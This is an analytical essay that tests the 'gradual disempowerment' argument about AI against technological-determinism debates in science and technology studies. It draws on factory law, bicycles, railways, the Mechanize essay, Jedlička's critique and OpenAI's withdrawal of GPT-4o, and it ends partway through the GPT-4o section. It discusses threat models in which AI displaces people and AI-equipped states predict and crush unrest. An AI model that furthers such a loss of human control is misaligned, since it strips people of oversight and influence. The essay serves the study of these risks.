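# Does AI competition force human disempowerment? The case against technological determinism, tested on AI

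## The disempowerment argument and the research that disputes its kind

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the fullest case for expecting it. They argue that it can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power, because firms, governments and private people hand over work and decisions when their rivals do, and those who refuse fall behind.

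Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how societies and their technologies shape each other, have written many histories of machines that now look inevitable, and found disputes, rival designs and luck in their development. If these histories show that people shape technologies, they seem to count against the claim that competition over AI leaves people no choice. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because a history of one machine can weaken one step of the disempowerment argument without affecting the others. It therefore helps to lay out the steps separately.

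### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six core claims. For comparison with historical cases, their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Substitution: AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in most of the roles they fill, including the ones that call for thought and judgement.
2. The competition premise: those who decline to hand work and decisions to AI lose their place to those who do.
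3. The reliance premise: institutions serve people largely because they need human labour, taxes and cooperation.
4. Reinforcement: losses of human influence in the economy, in culture and in the state make one another worse.
5. Irreversibility: past some point, people cannot win the lost influence back.

The rest of the argument depends on AI being able to replace human workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and doing sums, and people moved on to more complex work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which calculation to do. AI systems increasingly do both, which could leave displaced workers with nowhere to move to. They are also easier to multiply, because training a human expert takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of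 the computing. To show how heavily the present economy depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century. A sceptic can use the same figure, since the share held steady through a hundred years of mechanisation. Which reading is right depends on whether AI can do the complex work too, and the history of machines that couldn't do it doesn't settle that question.

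The competition premise appears most starkly in the paper's summary: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." A company that insists on strict human oversight would lose out to one that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers, because the AI would eventually decide faster and better. A government that relies on people for defence or economic planning would lose ground to one that doesn't. In cultural life, people who avoid AI would become isolated once it mediates much of conversation and entertainment.

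Kulveit and colleagues consider laws that require human oversight of critical decisions or tax AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the reason to get around it. And if only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. This argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". The premise holds only if the penalty for refusing is large and lasting, and the paper gives reasons to expect such a penalty but doesn't measure one.

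The reliance premise is less familiar. People keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they treat states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers as a main reason why states became more responsive, for instance by paying for schools and extending political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police and troops, who may refuse an order.

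Their example is the rentier state, which lives largely on outside income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Citizens who are not taxed take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. If a government lived on taxes on AI companies' profits in the same way, it would no longer need a productive population to fill its treasury, and it would lose one of its reasons to educate that population or listen to it.

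The comparison supports the direction of the claim better than its end point. Oil states still hire people to run their offices and serve in their armies, so they don't show what a state would do if it needed almost nobody. Oil money may also keep a state from building representative institutions in the first place, because the state doesn't have to bargain with its people, whereas the AI version supposes that states with long-established elections and courts would let them decay. Rentier states alone can't show how durable those established institutions are.

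The authors use reinforcement to argue against the hope that one part of society will rescue another. Economic power can buy political and cultural influence, as it did when the tobacco industry spent decades working on both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state instead of funding it, which gives the state more leverage over them. This moves the problem from the economy to politics, where the reliance premise already predicts trouble.

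Disempowerment would be irreversible if people also lost the usual means of correcting it. Strikes work only when employers need the strikers. Revolt has been the last resort against bad governments, but a security force equipped with AI might predict unrest and shut it down early. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may not recognise some of the harms at all. But they place the point of no return in the future and say intervention is still possible.

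The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows, crime may fall and elections continue, but people have less say in the decisions that matter. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and cultural exchange are in some ways livelier than ever, but who remain marginal within the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, either because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, or because a state that no longer needs them turns hostile. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because growth can hide the shift in power while it happens.

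### Technological determinism

The argument that machines improve and society has to follow resembles what scholars of science and technology studies call technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg divides this view into two theses. The first is that technical progress follows a single fixed course from less to more advanced, with every society passing through the same stages in the same order. The second is that social institutions must adapt to what the technology requires.

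Either thesis can be true without the other. A society might have a real choice among several designs, but whichever one it picks might reorganise everything around it. Or engineers everywhere might converge on one design while each country lives with it differently. Feenberg also points out that one part of the first thesis, that technology moves from lower to higher levels of development, is harmless because it doesn't imply that there is only one route.

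Feenberg found determinism commonplace in business and government, and *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a critique of research on information retrieval, describes it as dominant in computing, where people take a future shaped by AI for granted. Some critics bring the same charge against the disempowerment argument itself, among them Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*

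STS developed in opposition to an older, more pessimistic literature. In the middle of the twentieth century, the French thinker Jacques Ellul described modern life as subject to technique, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger made a similar argument. In Feenberg's summary, these theories reduce people to little more than objects in a mechanism they made themselves, with only a vague spiritual renewal to hope for. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, later took up the same theme, and Jedlička cites his 1977 book for the picture of a technology that develops more or less autonomously and overpowers society. These writers were mostly alarmed by what they described, but they shared the optimists' assumption that technology drives social change.

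In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians challenged that assumption by closely studying particular machines. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, recounts that Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman complained in a 1985 collection that social scientists studied the effects of technology but neglected the prior question of what had shaped it. Two years later Bijker, Hughes and Pinch (1987), in *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, gathered thirteen essays on subjects as varied as medieval galleys and eighteenth-century cooking stoves. The volume introduced a wide readership to a method that came from an article published three years earlier.

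### SCOT and co-production

That article was Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, without treating truth as the reason a belief won. Applied to machines, the rule requires sociologists to explain why a design succeeded without saying that it was the best one. A history that leaves out failures makes progress look like a straight line, and Pinch and Bijker noted that, by one count, 25 volumes of the history journal *Technology and Culture* contained only nine articles on failed innovations.

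Their approach, the social construction of technology (SCOT), explains a technology's form as the result of negotiation among the groups it matters to. A relevant social group is a set of people who share one understanding of what an artefact is and what is wrong with it, whether they belong to an army or a company or never meet. Interpretive flexibility means that different groups understand and judge the same artefact differently, so what one group considers a fault can attract another. Closure comes when the dispute ends and one meaning and design prevail. Before then, development resembles variation and selection. Several versions exist at once, only some survive, and the survivors look like a sequence only in hindsight.

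SCOT and the competition premise both describe a selection process, but they differ on who does the selecting. In SCOT, the groups who make, buy, use or object to a technology select it, and they can change their minds about what a good version would be. Under the competition premise, rivals select by outperforming each other, and the losers' opinion of the winning arrangement has no effect. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, built a limited form of determinism on this kind of rivalry.

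Pinch and Bijker's account of Bakelite, the early synthetic plastic, shows what such histories can establish and what they leave open. Few people saw much in Bakelite for about ten years after its inventor, Leo Baekeland, published the process in 1909, although standard histories start from its excellent properties and treat its triumph as natural. During the First World War, the market prospects for synthetic plastics got worse. In 1918 sellers dumped war supplies of phenol, one of Bakelite's ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether it would have succeeded without the dumping.

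This is good evidence against the idea that technology follows a single fixed path. It is much weaker evidence that people controlled the outcome, since nobody dumped the phenol in order to settle the future of plastics. The disempowerment argument is about whether anyone is in a position to choose, whereas some of the best-known STS findings are about whether things could have gone differently.

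The other STS concept that matters most for AI is co-production, which concerns knowledge as well as machines. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, uses the term to mean that a society's technical knowledge and the way it organises itself develop together, and that neither is simply the cause of the other. Clark Miller's chapter in that volume deals with climate. While experts understood climate as a sum of local weather problems, there was little case for a world body to govern it. Once they framed it as one global system, there was a reason for global institutions, which needed both scientific and political standing to do their work.

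Co-production avoids replacing technological determinism with an equally simple social determinism. Analysts can use it to identify forecasts that treat current institutions as fixed while technology changes around them. But Jasanoff herself says that co-production is an idiom for interpreting events, not for predicting them.

### Two questions for every case

A historical case counts for or against the disempowerment argument only if it bears on one of the argument's premises and its finding doesn't depend on something AI would change. A case in which people refused a machine bears on the competition premise only if they had rivals who adopted it. A finding about the reliance premise applies to AI only if it would still hold when institutions need people much less.

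The English debate over the Factory Bill of 1844, which Feenberg retells, illustrates the two questions. Lord Ashley wanted to limit the labour of women and children. Factory owners replied that it was inefficient to use adults for tasks that children did as well or better, and they predicted poverty, unemployment and the loss of trade to other countries. Sir James Graham, arguing against a shorter working day, said that in a close race with foreign competitors "such a step would be fatal". Regulation came anyway, and factories worked their remaining employees more intensively. Children went to school and later entered the labour market with more skill and discipline, which machine designers soon took for granted.

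The owners stated the competition premise in nearly the words that people now use about AI. They said that a country which declined to use its cheapest labour would lose to countries that used it. By Feenberg's account, the prediction failed. He gives no trade figures, so the case shows that British industry survived the limits, but not what they cost. Even so, it is a reason for caution when people with a stake in the outcome say that competition rules out a regulation.

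It is harder to say whether the finding carries over to AI. Factories that lost child workers still needed adults, so the reliance premise continued to hold, and schooling offset some of the loss. A law that kept people in jobs AI did far better would require employers to forgo an advantage that might grow every year, with no comparable offset in sight. If substitution holds, the owners' argument of 1844, a poor guide at the time, could be a better guide to AI. If it holds only in part, so that people with AI outperform AI alone in much of the economy, limiting the work handed to AI might prove as affordable as limiting child labour.

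## Is the disempowerment argument determinist?

The factory owners of 1844 treated a forecast about competition as a fact that Parliament had to accept. In a paper of August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences uses STS to criticize Kulveit and colleagues directly, accusing them of something similar. By determinism he also means a way of building scenarios in which technical progress sets the course and people mostly react to it. An argument can be determinist in this sense even if the people making it would reject the doctrine that machines develop by themselves, and Jedlička doesn't claim that Kulveit and colleagues believe that doctrine.

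His other target is a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that smaller harms, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems, could accumulate until they cross a critical threshold and cause a catastrophe, without any single decisive event. In Jedlička's summary, AI brings manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, which together weaken society until it collapses permanently.

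The two scenarios end differently, which affects how well his criticisms apply to each. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they may keep working well under the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People tend to notice breakdown, so it is harder to believe that the public would stay quiet in her scenario than in theirs.

No preprint replying to Jedlička seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but the paper he criticises already contains part of an answer.

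### Are there any brakes?

Jedlička's most basic complaint is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, whereas societies have always produced negative feedback too. Positive feedback reinforces a change, as when AI companies use their profits to weaken regulation and then make larger profits. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does.

This misdescribes Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The reliance premise describes negative feedback, since institutions that need people can't mistreat them without limit. Kulveit and colleagues add a cultural version, in which an ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, unless AI can keep it going without them.

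Kulveit and colleagues also write that "culture is reflective", meaning that people can deliberately guide and correct it through education, criticism and content moderation. They use the term cultural antibodies for learned defences such as societies' slowly growing awareness of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. They worry that AI will produce new dangers faster than people learn to recognise them.

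They even raise the objection that the state, the economy and culture might keep one another in check. They answer that a remedy can move the burden elsewhere, which applies to culture as well as to incomes paid out of AI profits. A government that regulates AI-made content to protect people from manipulation gains power over how they understand the world. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would guard against that, but would also make the government more vulnerable if AI had already distorted citizens' beliefs.

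A weaker version of Jedlička's complaint still holds. Kulveit and colleagues show that remedies can backfire, but not that they usually do. Even if a state paid everyone's income, its courts and elections might restrain it for generations, and they don't compare that restraint with the leverage the state would gain. Jedlička doesn't either. He names several restraining forces, including public reinterpretation of AI, organised resistance and people's tendency to defend a freedom they feel they are losing, but he doesn't estimate how strong any of them would be.

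### Would people resist in time?

Jedlička also objects that the public in both scenarios is passive and that social conflict is largely missing. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI, attempts to sabotage training data and the union campaigns of screenwriters. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

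He expects two hostile camps to form. The "AI-loyalists", as he calls them, would be people whose income depends on AI, from the employees of AI companies to their suppliers. The other camp would attract people who know AI mainly as the reason they lost their job or their independence.

Jedlička's charge of passivity is overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution. They also ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." Jedlička cites their comparison of people to cattle on an industrial farm, which he takes to mean that AI systems will have neutralised or placated the public. But the comparison describes people who can no longer understand or influence an AI-run economy, and it comes from the most extreme of the economic scenarios.

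He is mostly right about conflict. In the disempowerment paper, unrest appears mainly as something a state with advanced AI could predict and shut down. Companies lobby against regulation in its account, but the people who might organise against the companies barely appear, and nobody fights over whether the police should get such systems.

This gap matters because strikes and revolts still have their old leverage if people resist before AI can replace most workers and soldiers. The passage about AI-equipped security forces concerns a later stage. Disempowerment requires that people fail to act, or act and lose, while they are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this: growth hides the loss of influence, the benefits of each step are easy to see, and companies use their growing wealth to shape opinion. But these are claims about politics, and the paper gives much less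 support for them than for its claims about economic incentives.

Jedlička's history doesn't show that resistance works, either. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and writes that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order. His loyalists would have money and political power behind them. Conflict might even speed up disempowerment, since a government whose data centres are sabotaged has a new reason to buy AI surveillance. In a footnote, Jedlička grants that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to foresee social upheavals that people cannot, or start them itself. This concession is very close to the passage on security forces that he considers inadequate.

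So the riots are good evidence that the transition would cause unrest, but the disempowerment argument could still be right, as long as the protesters lose.

### Does everyone have to move together?

Jedlička also objects to the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI will be rolled out in roughly the same way everywhere. He expects the United States, the European Union and China to keep developing and adopting AI at different speeds, because their institutions have different histories. The EU's labour protections and welfare systems may help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment tightly. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

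His historical example is the width of railway tracks. An act of Parliament in 1846 settled Britain's "gauge war". The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become standard. Early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models openly and what they train them on, could have similarly lasting effects.

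The railway example shows that politics can determine a technology's form, in this case the track gauge, but railways spread anyway. Likewise, if every country handed most of its decisions to AI, using different models would do little to weaken the disempowerment argument.

Kulveit and colleagues also don't assume that all countries will act alike. Competitive pressure requires someone to move first, and their warning about limits that only some countries adopt is based on countries making different choices. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, for whom technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The image leaves out how one country's decision affects the others. If a rival adopts a technology and becomes richer and better armed, a country can still choose not to adopt it, but that choice puts it at a serious disadvantage.

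The charge of determinism does hold against the word "global". To justify that word, Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that a bloc as large and rich as the EU could not stay different for long. They describe a mechanism that might prevent it from doing so and cite Dafoe's work on military and economic competition, but they present no case in which a bloc of that size gave way to such competition.

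### The social singularity

Jedlička's own proposal starts from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI becomes as capable as people or starts improving itself so quickly that ordinary forecasting fails. He thinks the social upheaval that writers usually expect to follow this breakthrough could come first. People already expect the breakthrough, and they may act on that expectation strongly enough to redirect how they develop, use or govern AI. He calls such a break the social singularity. Protests or slow regulation alone don't qualify, and the break could come even if the technological breakthrough never did.

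Belief in a prediction can affect whether it comes true. In a bank run, customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Warnings of disempowerment might have the opposite effect, by frightening enough people into restricting AI to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope for something like this, since they write that it is still possible to intervene.

Jedlička accepts that anticipation may accelerate AI development as well as restrain it. A government that believes its rival is about to build superhuman AI, for example, has a reason to hurry. The social singularity is therefore a weak objection to the competition premise, because it could make competition worse. He also offers no way to tell when ordinary politics has turned into a singularity, and he says that its timing and character are hard to predict, so the concept rules out very little as a forecast. It is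 more useful as a warning against assuming fixed public attitudes when modeling AI's future.

He concedes that some paths may end in the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that events could follow their scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Societies have often corrected course, but he warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by the cases that came through it. There is no guarantee of the same luck with AI that is cleverer than people. He therefore disagrees with them about how likely a smooth slide into disempowerment is, and neither side gives a numerical estimate.

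### What a determinist argument looks like

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, embrace the charge of determinism. They set out their reasoning in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025), which compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival. The paper argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now. On this view, engineers who would prefer to build AI that assists workers have no real alternative to AI that replaces them, because somebody else will build the replacement.

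Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

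Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed independently as evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. It nevertheless had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, a concept of zero, tax officials and a professional army.

Their last examples are failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years.

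Much of this supports only the first of Feenberg's two theses, that technology follows a fixed course, and the inventors are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of industry, so their coincidence shows what tends to happen once those conditions exist, not that the conditions had to exist. It also isn't evidence for Feenberg's second thesis, that institutions must adapt to whatever engineers invent, which is the one that matters for disempowerment.

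The Aztec comparison has a more specific problem, which is that none of the Aztecs' neighbours used wheeled transport against them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, although they built wide paved roads. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas as pack animals. If he is right, a society can leave an efficient solution unused for centuries. That is evidence against a fixed sequence of inventions, but without a rival using wheels, it isn't evidence against the competition premise.

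A related objection is that nobody can predict the course of history from physics and incentives, because accidents and individual decisions can change it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. If he had told his superiors that the attack was real, the following decades might have been very different.

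Contingency is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the future is already fixed. It does less to weaken the competition premise, because contingency matters most where a few people decide. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so one director's change of mind could alter what they build. But adoption depends on a very large number of firms and agencies, and one that hesitates may lose business to the others.

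### Cloning and nuclear power

Anyone who claims that people can't refuse useful technologies has to explain the ones they have refused. Barnett and colleagues discuss two, nuclear power and human cloning. Regulation could nearly end nuclear power in the United States, they write, because coal, gas, oil and hydroelectric power did much the same job at a similar cost. They argue that the proper test is a technology without a substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite efforts to stop them. Human cloning looks like a better counterexample, since nobody has pursued it on a meaningful scale. They reply that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, and that a country would wait decades or even centuries for a real advantage because clones take as long to grow up as anyone else.

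Drago replies that they have changed their claim. They first said that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the prerequisites are in place, and now say this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people declined to develop can't have been decisive.

The charge of circularity is only half fair. Their explanation would be circular if they inferred a technology's usefulness from whether people had adopted it. But they have independent evidence in both cases. For cloning, they can point to the time a child takes to grow up, and for nuclear power, to the price of other fuels. A critic could test the narrower claim by looking for a technology that plainly offered a large and quick advantage but that rival states gave up anyway.

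But the narrower claim is no longer the one they started with. It amounts to the view that people can't forgo a technology if refusing it would soon leave them much worse off, and Barnett and colleagues still need to show that AI meets this condition. They also allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and they seem not to notice how much this concedes. Disempowerment depends on whether people use AI, not just on whether they build it. A country could have AI capable of running its courts and still keep human judges. Similarly, several states have built nuclear weapons, their own test case, but none has used one in war since 1945.

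Drago's example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before they were competitive, and they became cheap enough to challenge fossil fuels. He wants the same for AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He expects demand for it to grow as automation threatens more people, and hopes that wide use will bring its cost down, as it did for solar panels. His company builds AI systems aligned to individual users, so he has a commercial interest in being right, just as Mechanize has a commercial interest in persuading engineers that its product is inevitable.

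The renewable case shows that people can steer a technology, but they did so by helping the preferred option win on price, which Drago says took time. He worries that people may lose the chance to do the same with AI, because those who have lost their incomes can't pay for tools that keep them employable. The example therefore suggests how people could steer AI even if the competition premise is true, and gives little reason to think the premise is false.

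### What Kulveit and colleagues claim

The Mechanize essay and the disempowerment paper both predict that AI will replace most human work and that those who refuse it will fall behind. They differ over what follows. Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation and expect it to bring medical cures and abundance. Yet Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years, and two in three within a century. Mechanize answers, in a passage Drago also quotes, that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and that the wealth from automation will be widely shared. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep redistributing income once they no longer needed the people who receive it.

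In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technological determinist reaches the same worry from general principles. On this view, how a society produces things largely predicts how its rulers treat people, so a society that doesn't need its citizens' labour should alarm determinists more than anyone. The essay adds that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Canada, Australia and India all became independent of Britain, slowly and peacefully in the first two cases, but with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths in India.

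Kulveit rejects the determinism of the Mechanize essay. He accepts that humanity coordinates badly now, but objects that the essay ignores the possibility that people could learn to coordinate better. He describes a race between people building tools for that purpose and people making human labour worthless. In their paper, he and his colleagues list such tools among their remedies, including better forecasting, new means of collective bargaining and AI delegates that represent people's interests. None of these would be worth proposing if the outcome were settled. However, he gives little reason to expect coordination to improve as fast as AI does.

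The paper's summary states the competition premise without qualification, but the body mostly uses "could", "might" and "by default", and ends with remedies. Read as a whole, the paper claims that people will lose their influence if AI can replace them in nearly every role, if refusing AI carries a large and lasting penalty, and if nobody builds institutions strong enough to remove that penalty. Jedlička shows that the last condition needs much more attention than the paper gives it, but not that the claim is determinist in the way the Mechanize essay is.

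A conditional claim can be tested, but the obvious measurements would miss the most important part, which is why people adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and its role in forming policy. Rising figures would show that people were handing over work and decisions, but firms might be adopting AI because it gives them an advantage over rivals, because investors expect it, or because they wrongly believe that everyone else is gaining from it. Only the first reason supports the competition premise.

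Better evidence would come from comparing organisations that differ in how much they delegate to AI. The premise would gain support if companies that keep people in charge of important decisions lost customers year after year to otherwise similar companies that don't. A small gap, or one that closes as the cautious companies learn to use AI under supervision, would count somewhat against it. The differences Jedlička describes would allow the same comparison between countries. The most informative case would be a limit on AI that clearly puts a country at a disadvantage and that its rivals refuse to copy. Cloning and nuclear power don't qualify, because countries that gave them up lost little or faced only distant consequences.

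Even a limit that lasted ten years wouldn't refute a prediction that resisters lose "eventually". Kulveit and colleagues give no date. Until someone gives one, Drago's complaint that Mechanize can explain away every counterexample also applies to them.

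## The bicycle and GPT-4o: how a machine's purpose is settled

The bicycle is the standard example in science and technology studies (STS) of a machine whose design looks obvious only in hindsight. Pinch and Bijker used it in 1984 to show how the social construction of technology (SCOT) works, and the same steps fit a recent dispute over a chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and users protested until it came back. Both disputes were about what a machine is for, which is a separate question from whether anyone can do without it.

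### One bicycle, two machines

Around 1880 sporting cyclists rode the high-wheeler, or Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the big front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. That is about 4.5 metres on a 56-inch wheel and about 3.2 metres on a 40-inch wheel. To go faster without pedalling faster, a rider needed a bigger wheel.

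The riders were mostly well-off young men who cycled for sport, and they liked that the machine took nerve to ride. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, so a brick in the road could stop the wheel and throw him over the handlebars. Women and elderly men thought the machine too dangerous, and convention confined women to tricycles anyway. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

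In SCOT's terms, the sportsmen were one relevant social group, and the people who feared the machine formed others. A group's members don't have to use the machine, so Pinch and Bijker also count the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

Pinch and Bijker use "interpretive flexibility" to mean that groups can disagree about what counts as a working machine, and not only about what it means to them. A television means different things in different homes, but everyone agrees on what a working one is. They claim that with the bicycle, the groups' judgements led to different machines. Builders who catered for speed made the front wheel larger, and as late as 1892 there was a new Rudge Ordinary with a 56-inch wheel. Builders who cared about safety lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front.

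Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, one result of the work on safety, counts against the view that the best design simply wins. A chain drove its rear wheel, so it didn't need a huge wheel to be fast. In hindsight it looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers that later histories treat as dead ends.

### How the air tyre won

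A dispute over a machine closes when the relevant groups see its problem as solved. Sometimes persuasion is enough, even though the problem remains, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. For example, the makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower high-wheeler, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still dangerous.

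They call the other kind "closure by redefinition of the problem" and illustrate it with the air tyre. Dunlop promoted it as a cure for vibration, which was severe on the small wheels of the new low bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers didn't regard vibration as a problem. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads and to be hard to keep inflated, and the public laughed at how it looked.

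Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at that too, until the bicycle outpaced every rival. Race officials soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start over low bicycles with air tyres, and before long no serious racer used anything else. The sportsmen still didn't care about vibration, but they accepted the air tyre as a way to go faster.

Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898. They measure its progress partly by how much people had to explain. At the start, a writer had to describe each machine in detail. By the end, people understood without explanation that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

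Even then, agreement was partial and temporary. In 1896 manufacturers still offered sprung frames, a competing way to reduce vibration. About a century later, the mountain bike reopened the question of what a bicycle should be. Rosen argues in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that it also helped move the cycle industry from mass production to more flexible manufacturing.

### Competition on the racetrack

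The bicycle's history is usually told as a story about choice, but the races look much more like the competition premise. A racer who preferred the high-wheeler could keep riding it, but he would lose, whatever he thought of the air tyre. Within racing, those who declined the new machine quickly gave way to those who adopted it.

Pinch and Bijker answer that nothing made speed on a track the natural test of a bicycle. People could have judged bicycles by comfort or handling on ordinary roads. The later history of the recumbent, a fast design on which the rider lies back, supports them. It shows that the people who control a contest can keep a fast machine out of it. The Union Cycliste Internationale, the sport's governing body, banned the recumbent from races, and it has stayed at the margins of cycling ever since.

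They could do so because one body set the rules for everyone who wanted to race. Competing firms have no such body unless governments supply one, and competing states have even less shared authority over them. The pressure was also limited because most cyclists weren't racing. Someone who rode to work on a sprung frame lost nothing when a stranger bought air tyres. The case thus supports a conditional form of the competition premise, in which rivalry forces adoption where the contest is close and a single measure decides it. It doesn't show whether most of the economy meets those conditions.

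### Doubts about the history

Nick Clayton, a cycling historian, objected that Pinch and Bijker's account is inaccurate, and they published a reply. Keel assigns the exchange in his lecture notes, *The Social Construction of Technology*, as reading on both the bicycle case and the relevance of SCOT. An error in the case wouldn't necessarily invalidate the approach. If Pinch and Bijker were wrong about the tyre's early races, for instance, they would lose their example of closure by redefinition, but they would still have good evidence that people disagreed about the high-wheeler, because they quote advertisements, exhibition reviews and an advice column from the time.

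They also explain only how the sportsmen and the public came to accept the air tyre, and say that the engineers' conversion is another story. But the engineers had made the technical objections. If better manufacture or experience on wet roads answered those objections, the tyre won partly because it worked well, and the sportsmen's change of mind is only part of the explanation.

### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

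OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 6–7 August 2025 it made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Lai (2026) reports in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours, and that many of them gathered under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers, within days according to Lai and in under 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

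The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It retired the model despite what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called a second user revolt in *Fortune*. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That share may understate how many people wanted the model. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, as *Fortune* understood it to, the total includes people on free accounts, who hadn't been able to select GPT-4o since August. The figure doesn't distinguish people who had moved on from those who couldn't choose it.

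### What the model was for

*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* recommends finding the relevant groups by looking for people who talk about an artefact in the same way. Lai did something close to this for the protesters, though as a study of human–computer interaction and not as SCOT. The sample was all 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, from 381 accounts.

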